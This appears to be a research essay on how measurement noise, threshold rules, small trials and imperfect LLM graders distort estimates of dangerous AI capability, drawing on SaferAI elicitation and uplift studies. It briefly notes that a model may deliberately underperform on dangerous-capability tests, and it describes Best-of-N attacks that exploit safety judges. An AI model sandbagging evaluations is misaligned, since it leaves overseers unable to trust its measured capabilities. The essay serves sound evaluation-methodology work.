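SaferAI's pilot study gives some reason to doubt that they do. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts about a single step, the probability that a criminal group succeeds in creating and deploying malware. The experts knew the probability without AI was 25%. They estimated 30 to 35% with the language models of the time and 40 to 65% with a model able to solve Cybench's hardest tasks.

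Much of that last range comes from a disagreement between two discussion groups. By the fourth of the five tasks, the three remaining experts in one group put the criminals' chances at 55 to 60%, while the two in the other both put them at 33%. So the first group thought AI would add about 33 percentage points, and the second thought 8. The first group argued that many criminals have little technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second argued that competition puzzles are tidy, isolated problems, unlike real malware development.

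The five experts had discussed their answers within their groups, and one participant then revised an estimate for the first task from 75% to 30%. Their answers are therefore closer to two independent opinions than five. Two opinions this far apart give a standard error of about 13 points for the average, compared with about 6 points if all five experts were independent.

Some of the errors probably bias the slope. Participants saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and several felt inclined to raise their estimate each time, which would make the slope too steep. An expert who doesn't know what a puzzle implies may instead stay close to the 25% baseline, which would make the slope too flat. In the later cyber study, one expert gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of capability. Participants in the pilot also disagreed about whether "can solve" meant once or consistently. This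 is less of a problem for the slope, because if their readings scatter evenly around the stated level, they produce Berkson error.

Attenuation can return if analysts fit a curve to the experts' answers. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues related the experts' probabilities to each task's first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed. Some tasks take long because they are tedious, so solve time is a noisy measure of difficulty. One expert gave 45% for a task with a solve time of 42 minutes and only slightly less, 40%, for one with 123 minutes, because the second seemed to need less creativity. If experts respond to a task's real difficulty and analysts plot their answers against a noisy measure of it, the curve will be too flat.

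Averaging experts' answers can have the opposite effect. In the cyber study, their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers spread out more as the tasks got harder. If their errors multiply or divide the right answer by a typical factor of 1.6 at low capability and 2.7 at high capability (standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 on the logarithmic scale), the average of many answers is 1.13 times too high at the low level and 1.65 times too high at the high one, because overestimates raise an average more than underestimates lower it. The proportional rise between the two levels then looks about 1.5 times larger than it should. This is a bias only if the spread comes from mistakes. If it reflects real doubt about the world, the average is the right figure to use.

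The simulated experts produced a flatter slope than the human experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human estimates, but some of their quantities were as much as 70% lower. The gap in total risk widened as the tasks got harder, and some human estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times larger than the simulated ones. Nobody knows which group is more accurate, and the results for the other eight scenarios rely only on simulated experts.

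Expert judgement does carry some information, though. As a test, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline model and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three. But this was only one reviewer, and checking figures for attacks without AI is easier than judging what a hypothetical model could do.

### The error from treating a score as exact

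When experts supply the slope, noise hasn't flattened it, so it can't offset the luck in a high score. If an analyst applies that slope to a raw score, the result includes the full effect of the noise.

The size of the error follows from the running example, if the experts have the correct harm slope of b = 1.5. Let m be the mean of the comparison group and r the reliability of the test. Among models from this group that score W, true capability has a normal distribution with:

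mean = m + r(W − m)

variance = (1 − r) × Var(X)

For a model that scores 2, the mean is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and the variance is 0.25 (a standard deviation of 0.5). The plug-in estimate uses the raw score and puts the model's harm at e^(1.5 × 2) = 20.1 times that of an average model. Shrinking the score to 1.5 lowers this to e^(1.5 × 1.5) = 9.5 times.

The shrunk figure is too low because harm is exponential in capability. If the model is half a unit more capable than expected, it does 2.1 times as much harm, and if it is half a unit less capable, it does 0.47 times as much. Those two cases average 1.29, not 1. For a normal distribution with mean M and variance V, the exact result is:

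average of e^(bX) = e^(bM + b²V/2)

Here the second term multiplies harm by 1.32, so the correct expected harm is 12.6. The plug-in estimate is too high by a factor of 1.6, and applying shrinkage alone gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of 1.3.

Taking logarithms and subtracting the correct estimate from the plug-in one gives a formula for the error at any score:

log(plug-in ÷ correct) = b(1 − r) × (W − m − b × Var(X)/2)

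The plug-in estimate is too high only if the last bracket is positive, meaning the score exceeds the comparison group's mean by more than half the slope times the variance. In the example, this break-even point is 0.75.

| Score | Plug-in multiplier | Correct multiplier | Error of plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 1.9 times too low |
| 0 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 times too low |
| 0.75 | 3.1 | 3.1 | none |
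| 1 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 1.1 times too high |
| 2 | 20.1 | 12.6 | 1.6 times too high |
| 3 | 90 | 39 | 2.3 times too high |

The amount of noise affects the size of the error on either side of the break-even point, but not the break-even point itself. At a score of 2, the plug-in estimate would be 1.2 times too high with a reliability of 0.9 and 2.6 times too high with a reliability of 0.5.

About three-quarters of the models in the example score below 0.75, so their plug-in estimates are too low. But the plug-in estimate of the group's total harm is almost 1.5 times too high, because a few high-scoring models account for most of it.

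SaferAI's software lets the user replace a fixed benchmark score with a distribution. That distribution should be centred on the shrunk score, and in the example its spread should be 0.5, which is smaller than the test's standard error. An analyst might instead centre it on the observed score and use the standard error as the spread. This gives a multiplier of 29.2, which is 2.3 times too high and further from the truth than the plug-in estimate, because it adds the upward effect of the curve without removing the luck in the score.

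These errors depend on the exponential curve. If risk rises in a straight line, as it might when it is proportional to the number of people able to make a pathogen, the curvature term disappears and the break-even point is the comparison group's mean. Suppose a trial finds that 20% of 100 students with AI complete a task, against 10% of 100 students without it. The measured gain is the 10 points that Righetti supposes, with a standard error of 5 points. If true gains in the comparison group of similar trials average 4 points, with a standard deviation of 5, the best estimate of the gain is 7 points, and the plug-in estimate of the added risk is about 1.4 times what it should be. A safeguard that blocks a fixed share of attacks would lower both risk estimates by the same proportion, leaving that ratio unchanged.

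### Choosing the comparison group

The figure of 12.6 assumes that the new model comes from the same group as all earlier ones. This is a poor assumption for a frontier model, because developers usually train frontier models to be better than their predecessors. One could instead centre the comparison group on a forecast from the trend in earlier models' scores.

Suppose the trend points to a true capability of 1.5 for the new model, with the same standard deviation of 1. A score of 2 is then due much less to luck, on average, and the mean true capability for that score is 1.875. The correct multiplier is 22.1, so the plug-in estimate of 20.1 is slightly too low. The break-even point moves from 0.75 to 2.25.

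But the sign also depends on how precise the forecast is:

| Comparison group | Mean | Standard deviation | Correct multiplier at a score of 2 | Plug-in estimate of 20.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier models | 0 | 1 | 12.6 | 1.6 times too high |
| Precise trend forecast | 1.5 | 0.5 | 15.4 | 1.3 times too high |
| Rough trend forecast | 1.5 | 1 | 22.1 | 1.1 times too low |
| None (every capability equally likely) | – | – | 29.2 | 1.5 times too low |

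An analyst can estimate the precision of a forecast from how far earlier models' scores fell from the trend. Those misses include evaluation noise as well as real differences in capability, so the analyst must first subtract the noise variance. If the misses have a standard deviation of 0.76, their variance is 0.58. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.33 leaves 0.25, which gives the precise forecast in the table. If the standard deviation is 1.15, the same subtraction gives the rough forecast. Ten earlier models are too few to tell the two forecasts apart, because with a measured standard deviation of 0.76, the true one could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.4.

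For a new frontier model, it seems best to shrink the score towards a trend forecast, and the analyst will often not know whether the plug-in estimate is too high or too low. Its error is fairly small in both trend cases, and much smaller than the disagreement among SaferAI's experts. Shrinking towards the old models is a worse choice. If the rough forecast is right, it gives 12.6 when the answer is 22.1, which is less accurate than using the unadjusted score.

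There are exceptions. A small model built to be cheap may belong with older models of similar size, and a model trained by a new method may not fit any trend. The analyst should choose the group before seeing the score, because it is easy to pick the one that gives a convenient answer afterward. Reporting the result for two groups shows how much it depends on the choice.

More testing also makes the choice matter less. If the new model takes two independent tests and averages 2, the correct multiplier is 15.4 with the old models as the comparison group and 21.2 with the rough forecast. With one test, the range was 12.6 to 22.1.

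### Where success levels off

A rising probability of success cannot make harm grow exponentially for long, because it cannot exceed 100%. The malware step in SaferAI's pilot starts at 25%. Multiplying that by 20.1 would give about 500%, and even certain success would only multiply harm by four. Any larger increase has to come from more attackers, more attempts or more damage.

The probability of succeeding at a step typically follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. The curve steepens while success is rare, as the curve for exponential harm does, and flattens as success becomes nearly certain. Uncertainty about capability therefore raises the expected probability of success at a hard step and lowers it at an easy one.

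In this example, the chance of success at each of three steps follows a cumulative normal distribution. Each curve rises from 16% to 84% over one unit of capability, but at a different point on the scale. The table gives the chance of success for the model that scores 2, with all earlier models as its comparison group.

| Capability at which half of attempts succeed | Raw score (2) | Shrunk score (1.5) | Correct expectation |
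|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (hard step) | 16% | 2% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 (easy step) | 99.9% | 98% | 92% |

For the hard step, the shrunk score gives an answer 3.5 times too low, because it leaves out the chance that the model is better than expected. Ignoring this uncertainty also makes the answer for the easy step too high, but only by 6%, since a probability has little room to rise above 92%. The overestimate at easy steps therefore affects total harm less than the underestimate at hard steps. The overestimate matters more to someone relying on a defence that fails when the attacker succeeds, because the defence has an 8% chance of holding and the shrunk score gives 2%.

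SaferAI avoids the flattest part of the curve. To save the experts' time, Murray and colleagues leave out the effect of AI on steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without it, so noise in the score can't affect those steps.

The width of an expert's range can also shift the average. In two of SaferAI's scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, adding the AI of late 2025 lowered the estimated risk below the baseline. This was partly because the simulated experts thought the tools would cause friction. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, where long tails had raised the average. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore comes from the change in stated uncertainty and doesn't imply that attackers became less effective.

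### Uncertainty that the steps share

Suppose that an attack has five steps, and that the chance of success at each is either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. An analyst might take the average, 0.3, and calculate 0.3⁵ = 0.0024. This is right if the five unknown values are unrelated. But they may all depend on the same unknown, such as how capable the attackers' AI really is, so that either all five are 0.1 or all five are 0.5. The attack then succeeds with probability:

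½ × 0.1⁵ + ½ × 0.5⁵ = 0.0156

That is 6.4 times higher. Almost all of the risk comes from the case in which every step is easy, and averaging each step separately hides that case. A Monte Carlo simulation that draws a separate value for each step will also average 0.0024, so simulation alone does not solve the problem.

Ignoring the shared uncertainty makes the estimate of expected damage too low, but the estimated probability of any damage too high. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, an analyst who ignores it expects 2.4 successful attacks, when the right figure is 15.6. The same analyst puts the chance of at least one success at 91%, when it is only about 50%, because if every step is hard, there will probably be no successes.

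Shared uncertainty lowers the chance of success when an attacker needs only one of several routes to work. If each of two routes is equally likely to have a 0.1 or 0.5 chance of working, at least one works 51% of the time when the two chances are independent and 47% of the time when they are always the same. The effect is small in this example, but it is the opposite of the effect on a chain of steps, where shared uncertainty raises the chance of success.

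Evaluation noise is shared across factors because one score affects many of them. Suppose the slope of 1.5 is the sum of 0.4 from the number of attackers, 0.3 from their attempts, 0.5 from the probability of success and 0.3 from damage. For the model that scores 2, with all earlier models as its comparison group, the correct multiplier is 12.6. Drawing a separate capability value for each factor would give 10.2, about a fifth too low.

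*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events. SaferAI's own models account for some of these dependencies. Experts estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded, which reflects that attackers who get through the early steps tend to be more skilled. Factors tied to a benchmark also all use the same score. If the analyst gave that score a distribution, the model would correctly apply the same noise to all of them, but the published runs use fixed scores.

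The simulation also draws all its values from one expert at a time. If half of the experts gave every step a chance of 0.1 and the other half gave 0.5, it would correctly give an overall chance of 0.0156. But if each expert was unsure between 0.1 and 0.5, it would give 0.0024, because it draws an expert's values for the different steps separately. An expert who doubts that competition puzzles are good evidence about real attacks would have the same doubt at every step, but the simulation treats the doubt at each step as independent.

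The models leave out two other links. Murray and colleagues note that more people would probably attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, but the models connect the number of attackers with the probability of success only through the benchmarks that both depend on. The models also treat the two benchmarks as separate inputs. If an analyst gave each benchmark its own distribution, the computer would draw the scores independently, although a system that is strong on Cybench is likely to be strong on BountyBench too.

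These omissions probably make the estimate of expected harm too low, although nobody has measured by how much. Murray and colleagues point to a systematic error that all the scenarios share. Evaluators may fail to draw out a system's full ability, which would lower every estimate.

The software would need only modest changes to handle the noise. In each run, it could draw one value of true capability from the distribution around the shrunk score and use it for every factor. It could also draw one value for how well benchmark performance carries over to real attacks and use that for every factor. The second change would require asking the experts how strongly their uncertainties about different factors are correlated, because they currently give only a range for each factor.

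## Capability thresholds, best scores and significant results

Many developers never calculate an expected harm. They only check whether a model's score has reached a capability threshold.

### False and missed crossings

In the running example the threshold is a true capability of 2, which 2.3% of models exceed. Noise spreads the scores out, so 4.2% of models score above 2. An analyst who counts those scores will think dangerous models are 1.8 times as common as they are.

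The count comes out too high because far more models lie just below the threshold than just above it, so noise moves more models above the threshold than below it. Out of 10,000 models, 228 truly exceed the threshold, but 67 of these score below it (missed crossings). Another 255 models score above the threshold although their true capability is below it (false crossings). In total, 416 models look dangerous, but only 161 of them (39%) are.

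A more reliable test reduces the excess. The share of models scoring above 2 would be 7.9% with a reliability of 0.5 and 2.9% with a reliability of 0.9.

Noise makes the measured number of dangerous models too high when few models are past the threshold and too low when most are. For example, if a new generation has an average true capability of 3, with the same spread and noise as before, 84% of its models exceed the threshold of 2, but only 81% score above it.

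### What a single score says about a single model

Suppose a developer is deciding about a single model, which passes because it scores 1.8, just below the threshold of 2. Among models with this score, true capability has a mean of 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.35 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The threshold is 1.3 standard deviations above that mean, so there is about a 10% chance that the model's true capability is over the threshold. A developer who treats the score as exact will put that chance at zero.

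If the model scores 2.2 instead, someone who ignores noise will put the chance that its true capability is above the threshold at 100%, when it is only 24%. Ignoring noise therefore makes the risk estimate too high when the score is above the threshold and too low when it is below.

These chances also depend on the comparison group. The last column of the table uses the previous section's rough trend forecast, which has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

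| Score | Score taken as exact | All earlier models | Rough trend forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.6% | 4% |
| 1.8 | 0% | 10% | 29% |
| 2.2 | 100% | 24% | 52% |
| 3.0 | 100% | 69% | 89% |

For a new frontier model, which probably belongs in the last column, a narrow pass is weak reassurance.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of how leading developers test for dangerous abilities, makes a similar point about distance from a threshold. If a model is far from the threshold, even a large measurement error would not put it close, but near the threshold small improvements in score could matter. Developers may choose to send too many models for further testing, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. At that stage, wrongly judging that a model has crossed the threshold only wastes time and money, unless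 the analyst stops there and reports the model as dangerous, which would distort the risk estimate.

Some developers use an older model, already judged safe, as the threshold. If a new model scores lower on biology benchmarks, they treat it as safe too. Both scores contain noise, so in the running example, a new model that is truly half a unit more capable than the old one would still score lower 27% of the time. Frontier Model Forum describes checking that the new model scores *consistently* lower, which makes this error much less likely. If the noise in three benchmarks were independent, the more capable model would score lower on all three only 2% of the time. Giving both models the same questions also helps, because some of the question noise cancels.

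### Concluding that a capability is absent

Evaluators often measure the most dangerous abilities by counting successes. A model might attempt an attack 30 times and never succeed. The plug-in estimate of its success rate is zero, which is almost certainly too low.

A model can have a capability and still fail all 30 trials of a test. If its true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 30 trials, this chance is 5% when p is 9.5%, so evaluators who see no successes can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 9.5%. A model with a rate of 9.5% would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 63% of the time.

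The 9.5% is an upper bound, so using it as the estimate would usually overstate the risk. If every rate from 0 to 100% had been equally likely before the test, the expected rate after 30 failures would be about 3%. If most similar models have rates near zero, the expected rate would be much lower.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treat this as a hypothesis test that starts by assuming danger. The evaluator chooses a success rate p₀ that would be unacceptable and claims that the capability is absent only if so few successes would be unlikely at that rate. With no successes and 95% confidence, the condition is:

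(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Ruling out a rate of 1% therefore takes 299 trials without a success, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. If the model succeeds once, the evaluator needs 473 trials in total to rule out 1%. Thirty trials are too few to rule out 1% whatever the outcome, because a model with a rate of exactly 1% would have no successes in 30 trials 74% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power to support the policy claims based on them. The evaluators had not run enough trials to tell whether the models were dangerous.

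Trials cost money, especially when each takes hours, so the paper proposes a sequential test to reduce the number needed. After every trial, the evaluator checks whether the results fit either the unacceptable rate or a specified lower rate much better than the other, and stops if they do. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average.

The paper also covers evaluators who test for many capabilities at once. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests. If an evaluator reports separately on ten capabilities and wants at most a 5% chance that any claim of absence is false, each test can have at most a 0.5% chance of error. Ruling out a 1% rate then takes 528 trials per capability instead of 299. A Simes correction, which considers the ranked results together, can be less strict. But a developer who will release a model only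 if it passes all ten tests needs no correction. A model with a dangerous capability would have to pass the test for that capability to be released, and the chance of that is already at most 5%.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. Thirty attempts at one task are weak evidence about performance on other tasks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that current practice assumes, without stating it, that a model is unlikely to have a dangerous ability if evaluators can't get it to do well on stand-in tasks. That assumption can fail if the prompting is poor, tools are missing, or the model deliberately underperforms. These errors are systematic, so running 3,000 trials instead of 30 would narrow the interval but give the same false reassurance.

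### Many tests and the best of many scores

The more tests evaluators run on a harmless model, the more likely they are to get at least one false alarm. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. In the running example, a model with a true capability of 1, a full unit below the threshold, has a 4.2% chance of scoring above 2 on one test and a 35% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent tests. These figures are lower when the tests share noise, such as the same lenient judge, because their false alarms then tend to occur together.

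The result depends on the rule for combining the tests. The table compares three such rules for the 10,000 models above, 228 of which truly exceed the threshold.

| Rule for calling a model dangerous | Called dangerous | Correctly | Falsely | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, score above 2 | 416 | 161 | 255 | 67 |
| Two tests, either score above 2 | 656 | 203 | 453 | 25 |
| Two tests, both scores above 2 | 176 | 118 | 58 | 110 |

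Developers can easily adopt the last rule without noticing, because they will want to check a score that crosses the threshold but will rarely ask for a second test when the score stays below it. Counting a crossing only when a retest confirms it removes most false alarms but misses nearly half of the dangerous models. The number of models called dangerous then goes from too high to too low. Averaging the two scores works better than letting the second overrule the first.

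Tests for bottlenecks have the same problem. Experts may believe that an attacker needs four separate abilities, so a model lacking any one of them is safe. Frontier Model Forum describes assessments that work this way. Suppose a model has all four abilities, and each test independently has a 10% chance of missing the ability it measures. The chance that at least one test comes back negative and the developer clears the model is then 34%, and adding tests of other required abilities would raise it, making the risk look smaller.

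#### Picking the highest score

Someone who runs a test ten times and reports the best result will overstate the model's true capability. In the running example, the best of ten independent scores is on average 0.89 above the true capability. A model with a true capability of 1 would typically get a best score of about 1.9, and the harm estimate based on that score would be about 3.8 times too high. The average of the same ten scores would have a standard error of only 0.18.

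Reporting the best of several runs exaggerates the score less when the runs use the same tasks and the same judge, because most of the noise is then the same in every run. In the SWE-bench experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten identical runs were 2 to 6 percentage points apart, so the best was probably 1 to 3 points above the average.

Picking the highest-scoring model has a similar effect. Among 20 models from the example, the highest score averages about 2.2, but the models that get it have an average true capability of 1.6.

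Evaluators still have good reason to measure a model's best performance, because an attacker won't use a clumsy prompt if a better one is available. Frontier Model Forum describes "maximal capability evaluations", in which testers act as attackers with different levels of skill and money. They may remove safety restrictions, give the model better tools or train it further on the dangerous task. Any improvement that lasts when they repeat the test is part of the model's true capability under those conditions.

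Whether the highest score exaggerates risk depends on whether an attacker would benefit from the same luck. If a model writes a working exploit in one attempt out of ten, an attacker who can try ten times and keep any exploit that works has a 65% chance of getting at least one. An evaluator should then report the chance of success within ten attempts, because reporting 10% understates the risk. But if a score was high because the test happened to contain easy questions or the judge was generous, the attacker gains nothing from that luck.

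When evaluators search for a good prompt, the best score can reflect both real improvement and luck. Suppose they try 20 equally good prompts, and chance gives each score an independent standard error of 5 points. On average, the best prompt will appear about 9 points better than it is. If some of the prompts really are better, part of the gain is real. Evaluators can estimate that part by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and measuring its score on another.

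This kind of luck can hide a failure to draw out the model's full ability, because it raises a score that the failure lowered. Nothing makes the two errors equal in size, so evaluators can't rely on them to cancel out.

### When only significant results count

Researchers often report an effect, or pay attention to it, only if it is statistically significant. Like selecting the best scores, this favors estimates that are too high by chance. A statistically significant harm slope therefore may not be a lower bound on the true slope, even though noise in capability scores flattens the slope on average.

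Eric Loken and Andrew Gelman argued against this reasoning in *Measurement error and the replication crisis*, a 2017 article in Science. An estimate usually has to be at least about twice its standard error to be significant. A noisy study has a large standard error, so only a large estimate can be significant, even if the true effect is small. In an interview about the article, Gelman (2017) said that a significant result from a very noisy study is more likely to be an overestimate and may have the wrong sign. He considers it a fallacy to think that an effect must be strong because it showed up despite the noise.

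The exaggeration can be large. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* gives the example of a study with a 10% chance of detecting a small true effect. Significant estimates from such a study are on average about 3.5 times the true size. Selection causes only part of this, because the calculation ignores the sign of each estimate, which gives a ratio of 1.4 even when non-significant results are included.

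Loken and Gelman's article made a stronger, now disputed claim that adding measurement error can increase the estimates in small studies. Haslbeck's *Deconstructing ‘Measurement error and the replication crisis’* found from their simulation code that their scatter plots didn't select for significance. Loken and Gelman told him that they meant their argument to apply only with such selection. Without it, measurement error makes overestimates less common at any given sample size. Replication Index's *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis* (2023) reports that Gelman later asked on his blog whether the article contained a mistake.

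A further post, Replication Index's *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023), concludes that selection for significance inflates estimates but measurement error still shrinks them. It describes a new simulation of 10,000 studies, each with a sample of 50, a true correlation of 0.15 and a reliability of exactly 80%. Measurement error lowered the average estimate to 0.12. Even after selection for significance, the noisy measure gave the weaker estimate in most cases.

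Both sides seem to be partly right, as the harm slope shows. Suppose the true slope is only 0.3 and an analyst has 20 models, with other influences scattering log harm by 1.5 as before. If the capability scores were exact, a positive estimate would have to reach about 0.7 to be significant, more than twice the true slope. With the noise of the running example, it would have to reach only about 0.6, because noise spreads out the scores, which lowers the slope's standard error. Noise in the scores therefore slightly reduces the exaggeration, but noise in the measure of harm makes it much worse. If log harm scattered by 3 instead of 1.5, a significant estimate would have to reach about 1.4, nearly five times the true slope.

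Gelman uses "noise" for all of these, including small samples and unmeasured influences, and in that broad sense his warning holds. An analyst who finds a significant slope from a few models can't call it a lower bound on the true slope, even if evaluation noise is the only measurement problem. But selecting for significance matters little when the true slope is steep. With the slope of 1.5 in the running example, a sample of 20 models would give a significant result about 90% of the time, and the significant estimates would average about 1.2, still well below the true slope.

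### A laboratory trial of AI assistance

Uplift trials compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. The researchers know exactly who had access, so noise in the predictor can't shrink the estimated effect. But most trials are small, and success at hard tasks is rare, so the results are very uncertain.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of laboratory work in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of the time, with safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was completing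 the three core tasks.

Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant, and the interval includes both a large reduction in success and a rate more than two and a half times as high.

Entering this result in a risk model as "no uplift" would be a mistake, because the trial could easily have missed a real uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

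A significant result would have misled in the other direction. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 to reach significance, a ratio of about 2.6. If the true ratio was 1.4, any significant result would have overstated it by at least about 80%.

The figure of 1.4 comes from an analysis that Hong and colleagues added after seeing how few people had finished. They pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in difficulty and individual skill. For a typical task, AI access multiplied the chance of success by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. For the core tasks, the estimate was 1.32. The late choice of analysis calls for some caution, but other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled results. People with AI also got further, with higher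 completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

For estimating expected harm, the pooled figure is better than either verdict from a significance test. If harm is proportional to the number of people who succeed, a ratio of 1.42 raises expected harm by 42%. An analyst who enters "no uplift" omits this increase, while one who enters the upper limit of 2.62 as the best guess overstates it.

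Only one of the comparisons of task success rates was significant. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (P = 0.025). In the full sample the difference was smaller and just short of significance. The team made ten comparisons, covering the main outcome and four separate tasks in two sets of participants, so one false alarm would not be surprising. The chance of at least one would be 40% if the tests were independent, but it is lower here because the comparisons overlap. AI may well have helped with this task, since the AI group also finished it about six days sooner, a significant difference (P = 0.02). But an analyst who applied this one task's success rates to the whole process would be selecting the best score.

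The trial was more informative about absolute rates. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The confidence interval for the AI group's rate ends at about 13%, so 27% was much too high. But the predicted ratio between the two groups' rates, 2.25, is inside the trial's interval for that ratio. A risk model that uses the predicted success rates would therefore need correcting, but one that uses only their ratio might not.

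To show that AI does not give a substantial uplift, researchers would have to start by assuming that it is dangerous, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi recommend. Suppose 6% of people succeed without AI and AI makes no difference. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate at 95% confidence, researchers would need about 400 people in each group, five times as many as in this trial. They could also choose tasks that more people finish, although success at those tasks might be weaker evidence that someone could build a virus. A larger trial would still cover only the models and users of its time. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, since better tools and more practised users could change them.

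## Rare failures counted by imperfect graders

The zero-success bounds in the previous section assume that someone graded every attempt correctly. An expert can read 30 attempts. But to measure a failure that occurs once in a thousand outputs, evaluators need many thousands of outputs, so they usually have a language model grade them, and it makes mistakes.

### How grading errors change the measured rate

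A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it clears. The rate it reports combines the real failures it catches with its false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 0.1% of a model's outputs are harmful, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are harmful, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The observed rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate, and only 8% of the flags are correct. If expected harm is proportional to the failure rate, the harm estimate is too high by the same factor. In the running example, evaluation noise would have to raise a score by 1.6 units, almost three standard deviations, to cause an error that large.

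A grader can also miss most failures. If 5% of outputs are harmful, a grader with 20% sensitivity and perfect specificity flags 1% of outputs, which is one fifth of the true rate.

The noise in the running example averages zero, but grading errors on a yes-or-no question do not. Mistakes on harmless outputs can only raise the measured failure rate, and mistakes on harmful outputs can only lower it. Grading more outputs therefore makes the estimate more precise without removing its bias.

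The two kinds of error cancel when there are as many false alarms as misses:

(1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate) = (1 − sensitivity) × true rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

break-even rate = (1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

A grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% has a break-even failure rate, at which false alarms and misses cancel out, of 0.01 ÷ 0.11, or 9.1%. It overstates any failure rate below 9.1% and understates any rate above it. When failures are rare, false alarms outnumber misses because there are many more harmless outputs to misjudge. The reverse happens when failures are common or the grader cannot recognise them. A grader that never raises a false alarm has a break-even rate of zero, so it can only understate the failure rate.

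False alarms also hide improvements. If a new safeguard cut the true rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the observed rate would fall only from 1.09% to 1.01%, so the model would still look dangerous and the safeguard almost useless.

### Which way real graders err

Checks against human labels have found errors in both directions. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting audio-language models from harmful requests, reports that in a check of 500 responses, the judge flagged 43 harmless ones and cleared 3 harmful ones. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused the request and then explained the danger or suggested something legitimate. The judge therefore wrongly flagged at least 8.6% of the harmless responses. At that rate, a model that truly failed 0.1% of the time would appear to fail almost 9% of the time.

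*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Compared with two safety experts' labels on 270 responses, the judge missed 26 violations and raised 10 false alarms. The paper concludes that its measured failure rates are lower bounds, but this holds only for models that fail often. Since 94.4% of the judge's flags were correct, about 72% of the sampled responses must have been unsafe, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity must have been about 87% each. The break-even rate for such a judge, at which misses and false alarms cancel out, is about 50%. For a model that fails 5% of the time, the judge would report a failure rate of about 17%.

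Repeated attempts make at least one false alarm more likely. In a Best-of-N attack, the attacker varies a prompt until a judge labels a response harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which audits safety judges against human labels, finds that this attack exploits judges' false alarms more than weaknesses in the models. If a judge has a specificity of 99% and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of labeling at least one of 100 harmless responses harmful.

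The clearest case of a grader missing failures comes from a working product, an assistant that takes food and drink orders. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the product's automated checks with a human reading of test conversations. The checks caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 confirmed defects in another, which covered 100 conversations. Across several batches pooled together, they caught about 18% of problems. The checks mostly missed problems that develop over several turns, such as the assistant losing track of which order the customer was confirming.

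Most of these misses came from the grading setup rather than the grading model's judgement. In one set of 220 conversations, the model flagged a suspected bug in 125, but its scoring form had no category for most of these bugs. The final verdict depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, not on the form. All 220 conversations passed, so the failure rate based on verdicts alone would have been zero.

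This was a single system, and the test conversations contained more of the problems it tends to miss than ordinary traffic would. But a safety grader whose instructions omit a type of harm could miss that harm in the same way. The human labels were imperfect too. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, most of their disagreements were over real defects that one of them had overlooked, so the true share caught by the automated checks could be even lower than 18%.

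### Correcting the rate

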